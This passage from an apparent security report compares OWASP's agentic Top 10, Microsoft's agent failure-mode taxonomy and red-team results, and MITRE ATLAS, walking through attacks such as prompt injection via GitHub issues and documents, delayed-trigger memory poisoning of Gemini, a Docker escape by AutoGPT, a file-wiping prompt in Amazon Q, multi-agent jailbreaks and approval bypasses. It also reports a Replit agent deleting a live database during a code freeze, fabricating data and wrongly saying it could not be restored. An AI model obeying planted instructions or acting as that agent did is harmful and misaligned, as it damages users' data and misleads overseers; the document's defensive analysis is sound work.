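The agent's program could have asked the owner to approve each step, but many users turn off such requests because there are so many. Invariant Labs recommended a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would stop the leak even if the model did not recognise the attack.

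OWASP files this case under the supply chain, which is debatable because GitHub's server was genuine and nobody had tampered with it. The attacker controlled only the text of an issue, which the server passed on like any other. OWASP's own tracker had coded the case as goal manipulation and poisoned communication two months before the launch.

The AutoGPT attack is older. In 2023, the company Positive Security showed that a web page could make AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, run an attacker's commands. In Sotiropoulos's account, AutoGPT received a routine task that involved visiting the page, where the text told it to download and run a script to continue testing. The script ran inside a Docker container, which is meant to separate a program from the rest of the computer. It then used a configuration mistake to escape and run code on the computer itself.

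Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published the Gemini memory attack in February 2025. He hid instructions in a document that a user asked Google's Gemini assistant to summarise. The instructions were to save "facts" about the user, but only after the user next typed a common word like "yes". The delay got around Gemini's restrictions on using tools while it processed outside documents, because the request to save a memory then seemed to come from the user. Gemini stored that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

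Google rated the danger as low. A user would have to open a malicious document first, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory. Sotiropoulos describes a more serious version in which Gemini gives wrong answers and does what the attacker wants weeks later. Rehberger showed that false entries could get into Gemini's memory and stay there, which such an attack requires, but he did not document weeks of harm to a victim.

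### The Amazon Q extension

The Amazon Q case is the only one of the six in which an outsider attacked a product in general use. Amazon Q is a coding assistant that many programmers install as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. The extension has more than 950,000 installations, according to a guide to the OWASP list by the security company Cycode.

In July 2025 an attacker found that an access token in the extension's public build settings had wider permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the project, and Amazon's release process sent the altered version to users on 17 July. The code contained a prompt instructing the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources until the system was close to its factory state. Amazon withdrew the version and released a clean one. Amazon said that an error in the attacker's code kept it from running and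 that no customer lost anything.

The attacker therefore got as far as distributing the instructions. OWASP classified the incident as both tool misuse and supply chain compromise, but its launch announcement cites it only as an example of tool misuse. An outsider had altered a component that users trusted, which is close to the definition of ASI04, the supply chain category. The GitHub exploit appears under ASI04 even though it involved no altered component.

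*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 agent failures, addresses such disputes by stating the evidence required for each OWASP code. ASI04 requires a component or update that is hostile, compromised or tampered with, and ASI01 requires content from an attacker that redirects the agent's objective, decisions or actions. Under these rules, the Amazon Q case belongs in ASI04 and the GitHub exploit in ASI01. The registry also allows several codes for one incident, so Amazon Q could stay under tool misuse as well.

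How a company classifies the GitHub exploit affects what it does next. If it treats the exploit as a supply chain problem, it might check the origin of its MCP servers, find that they are all genuine, and remain exposed to the same attack.

### The deleted Replit database

The case OWASP cites for rogue agents involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should make no further changes without his permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

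The agent also made up data and told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating the databases its agent uses for development from those holding live data. It also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without carrying them out.

Sotiropoulos writes in his slides that the agent "hid it and lied about it". That is how the episode looked to Lemkin, but it is hard to establish from the outside, because a language model can produce a false report about a deletion in the same way that it produces a false date or a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Elsewhere in the slides, Sotiropoulos puts "deceptive" in quotation marks and warns against imagining a Terminator film. Either way, the database owner can prevent such a deletion by not giving the agent permission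 to delete live data.

Of the six examples, four were attacks that researchers had made work, one was an intruder's attempt that did no known damage, and one, the only example with a known victim, was an accident. They support a narrower claim than OWASP made at the launch, when it wrote that "these are not theoretical risks", and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) repeated when it reported that the list came from real incidents. The examples are better evidence than imagined scenarios, and they were enough to justify fixing the products, but they don't show how often criminals attack agents or which of the ten risks costs companies the most.

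### Entries that began without an incident

OWASP's announcement names no event for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, and for ASI03 it mentions only leaked credentials in general. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI03 with a hypothetical coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token. During a handover, a second agent that should have fewer rights receives the token, and an attacker asks that agent to make a private repository public. The tracker lists a real weakness of this kind, which Zenity Labs found in 2025. Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio were public by default and did not require a login, so outsiders could find them and extract business data.

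ASI07 covers attacks on messages between agents. An attacker can forge or alter a message, or record a genuine instruction and send it again, for example to repeat a payment. In April 2025 the company Trustwave demonstrated an attack on the A2A protocol, in which each agent publishes an "agent card" describing its abilities. Trustwave's malicious agent exaggerated its abilities on its card, and the model that assigned the work chose it. The agent could then read the sensitive data that came with the task. Encryption would not have helped, because the malicious agent was the intended recipient.

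The tracker also lists a real-world attack under ASI07. In September 2025 somebody published a malicious MCP server that imitated software from the email company Postmark. It sent email as users expected but added the attacker as a hidden recipient. Koi Security analysed it and reported it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. OWASP also coded the attack under tool misuse and the supply chain. The supply chain is the better fit because users had installed a malicious tool, and no message between two agents was forged or altered.

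ASI09 depends on a person's mistake. In Sotiropoulos's example, a poisoned memory distorts an assistant's check of a payment to a supplier. The assistant tells a finance employee that it has verified the company's policy requirements and the payment is safe, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. The nearest case in the tracker is Pillar Security's March 2025 finding that an attacker could make the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor suggest code containing backdoors, which programmers might accept because they trusted the assistant.

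Shah's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)* lists countermeasures that include requiring users to confirm sensitive actions, warning them clearly about risks and using plain language for important decisions. The finance employee did confirm the payment, so the warning has to include something the agent could not have altered, such as the supplier's bank details from the company's own records.

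The first edition of OWASP's report on the state of agent security described plausible threats. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that the new edition links nearly every category to software flaws, vendors' warnings and reports of breaches. Most of the categories that lacked evidence at launch therefore now have some, although a flaw in a product is weaker evidence than an attack on a customer.

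OWASP also published a round-up of incidents from January to April 2026. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reported that one of the most significant was a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 gigabytes of data. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to look for weaknesses and develop ways to exploit them. The victims did not need to have any agents of their own, so a company cannot prevent such attacks by making its own agents safer. The Agent Incident Registry's rule for ASI10 includes agents that an adversary operates, so it can cover such cases, but this moves the entry away from its original subject.

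### Cascading failures

In a cascading failure (ASI08), one fault spreads and causes harm across a system. OWASP's *ASI08*, a public draft from October 2025, lists four possible starting points: a hallucination, a malicious input, a corrupted tool and a compromised memory. The company Adversa AI defines ASI08 by the spread of the error. This makes it broader than the earlier threat of cascading hallucinations, which covered only false statements.

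Sotiropoulos's example is a group of agents that defend a computer network. One of them monitors traffic and mistakes harmless activity for a coordinated attack. It alerts the agents that respond to attacks. They accept the alert as authoritative and start shutting down services and isolating parts of the network. The organisation suffers an outage even though no attack took place.

If the first agent mistakenly alerts four others and each disconnects 25 computers, one message takes 100 machines offline. If another agent then interprets their failure to respond as a sign that the attack is spreading, it may send new alerts and disconnect more. SC Media reports that OWASP's description includes both effects, which it calls fan-out and feedback loops, as well as spread between tenants, the separate customers who share one cloud service.

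Ordinary software can also fail in this way, as when one overloaded server passes its traffic to others and overloads them. Errors passed between agents can be harder to detect because the messages are in natural language. A false alert in fluent English is valid input for a language model, so it doesn't cause an error as a corrupted number might in an ordinary program, and the next agent may add an explanation that makes the alert more convincing.

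Shah lists countermeasures that restrict how far a fault can spread, including isolation between agents, limits on the rate of actions, tests of multi-step plans before deployment, and circuit breakers. A circuit breaker is software that stops further actions once something crosses a threshold. In the network example, it could prevent agents from disconnecting more than ten computers until a person has looked at the evidence. If the alert is real, however, the attacker gains time while the agents wait. A hospital or bank would have to decide in advance which machines an agent can disconnect without a human decision.

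Documented examples of cascading failures (ASI08) are harder to find than examples of most other entries. A backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, shows how fast a related problem can spread. Help Net Security reports that the altered package was available for three hours in March 2026 and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in that period. The case doesn't count as a cascading failure because people and automatic updates spread the package, rather than agents passing the fault to each other. To establish that agents passed on a fault, an investigator needs records from every agent in the chain, and without them may file the incident under its original cause.

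The entries on OWASP's list often overlap. The Agent Incident Registry assigns 964 OWASP codes to the 451 records within the list's scope, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 of those records have more than one code. Adding up the cases under each entry therefore counts many incidents more than once. The registry uses the codes as a search index and warns against treating them as a measure of severity.

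### Least agency

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. OWASP adds "least agency", which Shah explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs to perform safe, bounded tasks. Auth0, a company that makes login software, presents least agency as a way to address autonomy, which least privilege does not cover.

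Least privilege would limit the expenses assistant's account to one employee's claims. Least agency would limit what the assistant may do with that access unsupervised. The firm could let it prepare a claim but require the employee to submit it. The firm could also fix the order of the steps, so that the model extracts the amount from a hotel bill but cannot decide to search the mailbox again, write to a stranger or start another task.

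EchoLeak shows why limiting access is not enough. Copilot needed to read the employee's files to answer questions about them, but it did not need to be able to trigger a request to an outside server without the employee's involvement. Removing that ability stops the attack even if the model follows every planted instruction. Sotiropoulos similarly recommends combining access limits with dividing duties between agents and monitoring how people use those agents.

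Replit applied both principles in its response to the deleted database. It reduced the agent's access by separating the development database from the live one, and reduced its autonomy with a mode for planning without execution.

Least agency is harder to apply because autonomy has no obvious unit. An administrator can list the files an account may open, but two agents with identical tools can differ greatly in how many steps they take before somebody checks their work. The principle also conflicts with the reason for buying an agent. If employees have to approve every step of an expenses claim, they may find it quicker to file the claim themselves, and they may start approving requests without reading them, the weakness ASI09 describes. Firms can reduce the conflict by requiring approval only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as changing a bank account.

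The principle also applies to sequences of actions. TechRepublic describes a chain in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse, the misuse causes cascading failures, and people trust the result too much to intervene. A designer can break such a chain at several points, and limits on tools and autonomy don't depend on recognising the planted text.

### How OWASP made the list

OWASP (2025) reported that the list took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. The launch announcement mentions hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. These figures may cover different kinds of participation, from writing an entry to suggesting a correction.

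The group posted drafts in a public code repository in the autumn of 2025. In the discussion of the memory entry, OWASP's reviewers commented on individual passages and asked for a comparison with existing frameworks. Some entries' names changed during drafting. ASI01 was "Agent Behaviour Hijack" in the October tracker, and ASI06 was "Memory & Context Injection" in the release candidate. The press release of 10 December still used the old name for ASI01, so people who search incident records may need to use both names.

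OWASP also consulted organisations that use or regulate the technology, including Airbus, JPMorgan, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Financial Conduct Authority. An expert board then reviewed the work. Sotiropoulos's slides list eleven members, including Apostol Vassilev, who works on attacks against AI at NIST, and Vasilios Mavroudis and Josh Collier, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Others come from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Cisco and the agent security company Zenity.

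Sotiropoulos describes the method as a refresh driven by evidence from incidents and exploits, combined with expert opinion. That leaves considerable room for judgement, since four of the ten entries had no named event at launch. Including them was still reasonable, because companies were beginning to connect agents to each other, and leaving out forged messages until a public disaster would have made the list less useful. The order of the entries is less useful for deciding what to address first. A firm with one agent and no connections to others has little reason to worry about ASI07, while a firm whose agent can run code may want to start with ASI05.

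OWASP was still offering the December 2025 edition in August 2026, but had since published new evidence about agents in its incident round-up and its report on the state of agent security.

### Security vendors and the list

Many contributors work for companies that sell protection against the risks on the list. A sceptic could object that they have an interest in making the risks look numerous, new and difficult to handle without specialist products. Sales teams can also cite an entry in an OWASP Top 10, which appears to come from a neutral body.

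Some of the people who worked on OWASP's lists are employed by security companies that found weaknesses in AI products. Keren Katz, who co-led the Top 10, manages AI security at Tenable, which OWASP's tracker credits with finding three weaknesses in Google's Gemini. Zenity's chief technology officer sits on the review board, and two of its employees were core contributors to the list of seventeen threats. Zenity's researchers found the Copilot Studio weakness. Security companies also produced three of the four demonstrations among OWASP's launch examples.

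Security companies quickly used the list in their marketing. OWASP's press release included a statement in which HUMAN Security promoted its AgenticTrust product as a way to govern agents. On the same day, Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* explained how the company's Prisma AIRS product helps customers put the list into practice. OODA Loop's *The Real-World Attacks Behind OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* reproduced a text in which Koi Security announced that the framework cited two of its discoveries. Shah's guide ends by inviting readers to try Aikido's software, though it adds that the company does not claim to cover every weakness of agents.

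OWASP points to several safeguards against vendor influence. Its project describes itself as vendor-neutral, gives sponsors no special role in governance and publishes its material under open licences. The documents list contributors and their employers. Public drafts and the review board provide further checks, especially where board members come from NIST or the Turing Institute and have no product to sell.

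The rule about sponsors prevents a company from buying a vote with a donation, but an employee who volunteers to write an entry can affect the entry's content more directly. Disclosure lets readers notice a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Six of the eleven board members work for Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Cisco or Zenity, all of which sell AI or security products.

There is no sign that a company changed an entry to suit its product. Firms can apply much of the recommended protection with software they already have, for example by shortening the life of access tokens, capping the size of a booking or requiring approval for payments. Bias is more likely to affect which evidence reaches the list. Security companies publish striking attacks because these attract customers, while firms that lose money to a badly configured agent often have reasons to keep quiet. But the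 same commercial motive led Aim Security to find EchoLeak and report it to Microsoft before any known exploitation. Excluding vendors would therefore also exclude much of the best information.

Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, a member of the review board, praised the list in the press release as "a thoroughly validated foundation". In the same month, however, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) called its scope narrow and found that it lacks detail on how attacks appear in practice and is difficult to turn into controls. Cisco was presenting its own larger framework, so it had a reason to stress the difference. The complaint about scope partly reflects the list's limit of ten entries. The lack of detail is more serious, because "Agent Goal Hijack" covers a hidden line in an email, a poisoned web page and a false calendar invitation, and an engineer has to test for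 each of them separately.

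## Microsoft's list of failure modes, from forecast to red-team findings

Microsoft's AI Red Team wrote its taxonomy partly for engineers testing agents, who need finer categories than OWASP's ten risks. The first version, from April 2025, has 27 entries. Version 2.0, from June 2026, draws on twelve months of attacks on working agents, so readers can compare the failures the team expected with those it later caused.

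### Two divisions

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, sorts failures in two ways. It first separates security failures from safety failures. Security failures compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, as when an attacker changes an agent's goal. Safety failures typically harm users or society, and many need no attacker. The taxonomy also separates novel failures, which can occur only in agents, from existing ones, which also occur in other generative AI but matter more in agents.

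| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Compromised agents, injected agents, impersonated agents, multi-agent jailbreaks, agent provisioning poisoning, agent flow manipulation | Harmful content in messages between agents, unequal treatment of users, loss of an organisation's knowledge, goals that take priority over users' safety |
| Existing | Memory poisoning and theft, poisoned knowledge bases, indirect prompt injection, bypass of human approval, compromised tools, incorrect permissions, resource exhaustion, insufficient isolation, excessive agency, loss of data provenance | Poor transparency and accountability, parasocial relationships, amplified bias, impersonation of users, consent without enough information, hallucinations, misread instructions |

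Bryan and colleagues class indirect prompt injection as an existing failure mode, but they call it potentially the most significant one for agents because it can lead to so many of the others. Separating existing failures from new ones also answers InfoQ's objection to OWASP's first list, that most of its threats already occurred in chatbots. For each of the 17 existing failures, Microsoft explains why agents make it more likely or more harmful. Poisoned memory, for example, is more dangerous in agents because most designs depend on memory and the agent acts on what it retrieves with little supervision.

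Novel failure modes sometimes differ only slightly from existing ones. In Microsoft's example of agent compromise, an attacker uses a jailbreak, a text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, to make an agent reject all future requests. Jailbreaks were already common against chatbots, but here one person's jailbreak also changes the agent for everyone else, which is new.

### How the team built the first version

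The team used failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and then work out what each failure would cause. It tested existing agents, interviewed outside developers, reviewed code and threat models, and consulted Microsoft's security response centre and Office of Responsible AI. It also asked researchers about designs still in development, so the taxonomy covers some systems that few companies had in 2025, such as groups of agents that make decisions by consensus.

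When Microsoft released the taxonomy, it said the work was grounded in "concrete and realistic failures". A year later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* called the first version "largely forward-looking". Both descriptions may be fair, since the team combined its own tests with predictions. But Bryan and colleagues illustrate the entries with invented scenarios and do not mark which failures they had already seen, so readers cannot tell observations from forecasts.

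They also give no likelihood or severity for any entry. Each novel entry lists possible effects, but all six novel security failures have the same list, which runs from denial of service to harm to users. The shared list is little help to a team deciding which failure to deal with first.

A more useful distinction among the effects is between "agent misalignment", in which the agent starts to pursue a purpose its owner does not want, and "agent action abuse", in which it keeps its original purpose but also carries out the attacker's task. An expenses assistant that files the correct claim but also forwards ten invoices to a stranger is an example of agent action abuse. Its owner could easily miss the attack because the claim arrives as usual.

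### Failures that OWASP's lists do not isolate

Agent provisioning poisoning targets the process that creates new agents. A large system may create agents automatically and give each one a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. An attacker who gains access to this process can add text to each new prompt, such as a backdoor that stays inactive until a user's request contains a certain pattern. Repairing a single agent would not end the attack, because the next agent created would have the same backdoor. OWASP's entries on rogue agents and supply chains cover similar attacks, but neither points defenders specifically to the process that creates agents.

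Multi-agent jailbreaks can bypass filters at the system's entrance, where developers usually put them. The most common defence against jailbreaks is to block known patterns. In a chain of agents, an attacker can send text that contains no known pattern but leads the second-to-last agent to produce a complete jailbreak and pass it to the last agent. A filter at the entrance never processes that jailbreak, so the system would also have to scan the messages between its agents, which adds cost and delay. The attack is difficult because the attacker first has to work out how the agents are connected.

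Agent flow manipulation changes the order of the agents' work. Some agent software treats a particular word in an agent's output as a signal to stop. If an attacker gets an agent to end its output with that word, the process finishes early and may skip a later security check. In agent injection, an attacker adds new agents to the system. In one scenario, an attacker adds ten agents, all instructed to vote the same way, to a system that decides by consensus. If the system had five genuine agents, the attacker would control two-thirds of the votes without compromising any of those five.

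The safety half goes furthest beyond OWASP's lists. A scheduling agent might favour employees in the United States because nobody specified whose working hours matter, leaving colleagues elsewhere with late meetings. A company might hand its bookkeeping to an agent, forget how to do the work, and lose access to the agent when its supplier goes out of business. A vulnerable user might become attached to a personalised agent and grieve when an update resets it. Security teams would not normally look for these failures, and access controls would not prevent them.

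In another scenario, an agent assigned to add entries to an almost full database deletes all the existing entries to make room. Three months after Microsoft published this example, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database, though in different circumstances.

### The poisoned email assistant

The white paper includes one experiment, led by Giorgio Severi, which tested an email assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant had a searchable long-term memory and tools for reading and writing to it, and the model decided what to store and when to look something up. The assistant could reply to each incoming email, ignore it or notify the user.

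The experimenters first sent an ordinary-looking email that told the assistant to remember an instruction to forward future correspondence about the company's internal code to an outside address. Thirty test emails followed, ten for each of the three possible actions. The ten that called for a reply all concerned internal code and APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate, so these were the emails that could trigger the planted instruction.

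The attack succeeded in four of the ten cases. In the other six, the planted rule was already stored in the assistant's memory, and it did no harm only because the assistant replied without searching that memory.

Severi's team then changed the system prompt to tell the assistant to search its memory before replying. It did so before every reply, and the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%. A developer might make the same change because an assistant gives better answers when it looks up earlier decisions. But the search returned the planted rule along with the genuine notes, and the system did not check whether whoever gave a stored instruction had the authority to do so.

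The size of the rise is uncertain. If the emails count as independent trials, four successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. The new prompt also favoured the attack by singling out questions about code infrastructure, the subject of the planted rule. The explanation is better supported than the percentages, because the experimenters could trace the failed attempts to the missing searches.

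The poisoned assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a company that tested it with everyday messages would have found nothing wrong. With one wording of the planted instruction, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, while another wording made the leak much harder to notice.

Bryan and colleagues propose two countermeasures. The first, authenticated memorisation, requires outside approval or validation before anything enters memory. It would have stopped this attack at the first email, but users who have to approve every stored note may decide the memory isn't worth the effort. The second, contextual validation, checks whether a retrieved memory is relevant and accurate before it influences an action. To stop this attack, the check would also have to establish who was entitled to set the rule, because a rule about emails on code is relevant whenever such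 an email arrives. The experiment did not test either countermeasure.

Microsoft adds in its release post that developers can control the structure and format of stored items. If the assistant's memory accepted only fields such as a contact's name and current project, it could not store a forwarding rule. But the assistant could also no longer learn useful procedures from its user.

These percentages come from a 2025 experiment on a model that newer ones have surpassed. In a later experiment with a simulated market for agents, Microsoft found that GPT-4o and two smaller models were highly vulnerable to prompt injection, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to the same attacks. A company using a newer model would have to repeat the memory test to learn that model's rate.

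### Why Microsoft revised the taxonomy

Four developments led to version 2.0. Open-source agent software, above all OpenClaw, spread in early 2026 before security teams were prepared for it. MCP also spread, and software related to it received 99 CVE numbers in 2025. Computer-use agents, which operate programs through the screen as a person would, moved from research into commercial products. The red team also spent a year working on deployed agents.

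Microsoft writes that this work confirmed some of its predictions, disproved others and revealed failures it had not anticipated. Its post describes only the failures it added to the list. It does not identify the disproved predictions, which would be especially useful to defenders because they could spend less time on those failures.

### Seven new failure modes

Two of the new entries concern third-party components. In agentic supply chain compromise, a plugin, prompt template or tool description contains harmful instructions in ordinary language. Scanners can look for the malicious code used in conventional supply chain attacks, but here the code may be clean, and the agent misbehaves because its model processes the instructions. MCP and plugin abuse covers attacks on the protocol that connects agents to tools. For example, an agent may be connected to a trustworthy payments server and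 a malicious weather server. Because the descriptions from both enter the same model input, the weather server can include text that changes how the agent uses the payments server.

The entry for goal hijacking separates an attacker's aim from the method used to achieve it. The first version of Microsoft's list had an entry for agent compromise, in which the attacker gains control of an agent's instructions. In goal hijacking, the agent stays largely intact, but the attacker plants instructions that look like part of the task and redirect the agent's final goal. OWASP had listed the same problem first in its Top 10 six months earlier.

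Inter-agent trust escalation occurs when a compromised agent claims a false identity or greater permissions than it has. If the coordinating agent accepts the claim without checking it, the compromised agent gains the access it asked for. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy, except that the confusion is caused by a sentence in ordinary language rather than a system call (a program's formal request to the operating system).

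Microsoft uses the term "visual attack" for a weakness specific to computer-use agents, which had no real equivalent in the first version of its list. These agents receive an image of the screen, and the model chooses where to click and what to type. An attacker can hide instructions in text that is too small for a person to read but still legible to the model, inside a picture that the agent has to interpret, or in a part of the page outside the visible window. A user looking at the same page may notice nothing, so supervising the agent by watching the screen gives less protection than it seems to. A filter that scans only text will also miss instructions in an image.

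In session context contamination, an attacker introduces information early in a session that biases later decisions in the same session, without any one step triggering a safety control. For example, an assistant comparing suppliers might open a document with the false statement that one of them has passed the company's security review. Twenty steps later, the assistant recommends that supplier and skips the review. Memory poisoning would require the false statement to persist into another session.

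The last new entry is capability or architecture disclosure, in which an agent reveals details such as the names and formats of its tools, the structure of its system prompt or the rules that determine when it asks for approval. A chatbot that leaks its system prompt mostly embarrasses its owner, but an attacker can use an agent's details to plan an attack, for instance by writing a planted instruction that names the right tool and fills in its fields correctly. A company shouldn't rely on keeping these details secret, but disclosing them saves an attacker a lot of trial and error.

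All seven entries describe ways to attack an agent. The year of red teaming added nothing to the safety half of the taxonomy. This is unsurprising, because red teamers try to break into systems and are unlikely to come across slow failures, such as a company gradually losing the knowledge it needs to keep its accounts.

### A year of attacks on working agents

Microsoft's red teamers bypassed human approval steps more consistently than any other safeguard. Indirect prompt injection, their most reliable way into a system, also succeeded often, as did memory poisoning.

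They frequently used the two together. A single successful injection can affect later sessions if it leads the agent to store an instruction. The email experiment in the first version followed this pattern. The red team has since found it in deployed products, which makes it the most clearly confirmed forecast in the taxonomy.

Session context contamination and escalation in small steps were highly effective and difficult to detect. No single step, including the first misleading input, was clearly unusual when examined alone. A defender would have to analyse the whole session, which most of the systems could not do.

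Capability disclosure rarely caused damage by itself, but many of the most serious attacks depended on it. The red team often obtained the information just by asking the agent. In several engagements, a chain of attacks led from an outside input to an outcome such as stolen data, without any human action after someone started the agent. A test of the model alone would not reveal such a chain, because each step depends on the tools, memory and permissions around the model.

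Microsoft's post ranks these findings with phrases such as "high frequency" and "very high frequency", but does not give the number of engagements, attempts or successes. Microsoft's *3 takeaways* (2025) was more specific about the red team's earlier work, reporting more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* adds that 45% of these products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. Without similar figures for the agent tests, "high frequency" could mean six systems out of ten or sixty out of a hundred.

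### Attacks that need a network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) does include figures. The study, in which members of the AI Red Team took part, tested an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each representing a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. A timer activated them every few minutes, and they could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and transfer money. They had weeks of conversation history by the time of the tests.

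In one test, the researchers sent one agent in a group of six a message with instructions to disclose private data about its owner and forward the message. All six agents disclosed data and forwarded the message. It then returned to the first agent and continued to circulate for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack caused over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' owners. Greshake and colleagues had warned in 2023 that an injection could spread through email assistants like a worm, and this test showed that happening among agents on a working platform, though only in a small group.

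In another test, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few other agents to support the post. It attracted 299 comments from 42 agents, and some comments contained invented evidence. No record on the forum connected the accusation to the attacker.

The third test is the closest to inter-agent trust escalation. Three accounts controlled by the researchers contacted agents about the same fictitious audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One listed five of its private contacts and summarised their conversations, and another added the researchers' text to its own system prompt. The agents that tried to verify the story asked other accounts that the researchers also controlled. Asking a second agent for confirmation is therefore a weak safeguard unless the system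 can establish that the second agent is independent of the first.

In a fourth test, the attacker reached the target only through a go-between agent. The go-between rewrote the attacker's short request as a friendly questionnaire and obtained details of the owner's disability accommodation and medical schedule within five messages. The rewriting removed any sign of the attacker, so investigators would have to trace messages across the whole network to find the source.

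One agent wrote a post about privacy that became popular on the forum, and other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. The researchers treat this as an early sign of a defence, but it would be risky to rely on it because the false accusation spread through the same forum and votes.

Microsoft reports that even GPT-5 struggled in these networks, although stronger models had done well against injection in its simulated market. A network may therefore be unsafe even if a company has tested each agent separately and found it safe.

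### Countermeasures from the red team's findings

Microsoft groups the new countermeasures in version 2.0 into four areas. For the supply chain, it recommends that teams keep an inventory of everything an agent uses, including code, prompt templates and tool descriptions. It also recommends that they verify where each component comes from, fix its version and watch for changes. Treating a tool description as code means that somebody reviews any changed sentence before the agent receives it.

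For systems with several agents, Microsoft recommends that agents prove their identity cryptographically. A coordinating agent should not grant another agent extra permissions just because it claims a certain role or its message arrived from the expected place in a workflow. Cryptographic proof would have exposed the false role in the test with the fictitious audit. It would do less against the message that spread through six agents, since all six were genuine. For such messages, Microsoft Research suggests limiting how many times agents can pass a message on and quarantining messages that seem to be spreading.

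The system should also write approval requests from the actual tool calls, so that a misled agent cannot describe its action in harmless terms. It should break a combined action into its parts and require stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Fixed rules, not the model, should determine when a request appears. In the expenses assistant example, the employee would then see the new bank account number, even if the agent called the change a routine update.

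To protect long sessions, developers should record the source of each item in the model's input, keep trusted instructions apart from retrieved text, and limit how much outside material can accumulate. The separation is worthwhile, although, as David C warned, such marking cannot rule out an attack.

None of the four areas deals directly with visual attacks or capability disclosure, but Microsoft requires testing for both in any agent that handles live data or outside content. A team that finds either weakness will have to rely on general measures, such as restricting which screens an agent can use. Microsoft also warns that component inventories and proof of identity are much easier to build in from the start than to add after deployment.

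### What one company's tests can show

Tests of deployed systems are better evidence than the scenarios in the first version because they involve real permissions, real tools and the safeguards that customers rely on. If a red team can steal data from such a system, its owner has a problem to fix, whether or not a criminal has found it. Repeated success across several products also suggests a weakness in how developers build agents, not just one team's mistake.

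The tests cannot show how often criminals use these methods. Red teamers have skill, time and permission, and they choose what to try. If they attempt prompt injection in every engagement and agent provisioning poisoning in only a few, injection will appear more often in their results even if both would succeed equally often. Calculating a success rate would require the number of attempts for each failure mode, which Microsoft's post does not provide.

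The sample also comes from one company. Microsoft's agents may share identity systems, development tools and design habits, so a weakness that recurs in them could be rare elsewhere. Other firms' agents may have worse weaknesses that Microsoft's engineers avoided. Microsoft also sells both agents and security software, so it has reasons to play down failures in its agents and to emphasise dangers that its security software addresses. It did publish that its own approval steps often fail, which counts in its favour.

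Outside testers could correct some of this. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced an External Red Team Alliance through which Microsoft works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts, who may try attacks that the in-house team would not think of. But their results will not represent agents in general as long as Microsoft chooses the partners and the systems.

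People who use agents report a different set of failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies them from the viewpoint of the person who delegates the task, gives the agent authority and bears the consequences. According to Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, the researchers, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, examined 163,487 Reddit posts, found 6,623 reports of failure and surveyed 73 experienced users. They sorted the failures into 23 types. Their central point is that an agent can complete a task and still violate the user's expectations about how to do it.

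Reddit posts have their own bias, because people write about failures they notice and find annoying. If an assistant forwards a user's invoices to a stranger unnoticed, the user won't post about it, but a red team would count it as a successful attack.

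## MITRE ATLAS and its record of techniques used against agents

MITRE ATLAS, which grew out of the 2020 matrix, describes the steps an attacker takes to cause the kinds of agent failure described in Microsoft's taxonomy. Unlike that taxonomy and OWASP's lists, it also grades the evidence for each technique, so defenders can tell a laboratory result from a method that criminals have used.

### The structure of ATLAS

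ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK. Each column covers a tactic, such as stealing passwords or getting data out of the victim's systems, and lists techniques for achieving it. Some techniques have sub-techniques. The three for prompt injection are direct, indirect and "triggered". In the triggered form, planted text takes effect when something happens in the victim's systems, such as when an email arrives and starts an agent.

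MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, contains 16 tactics. Fourteen have a counterpart in ATT&CK, which lets an analyst describe an ordinary break-in and the later attack on an AI system as one sequence. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers how an attacker reaches a model, from sending it queries to holding a complete copy. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on. Each technique also has a label for the systems it applies to (predictive, generative or agentic AI), or "enterprise" for conventional steps such as phishing.

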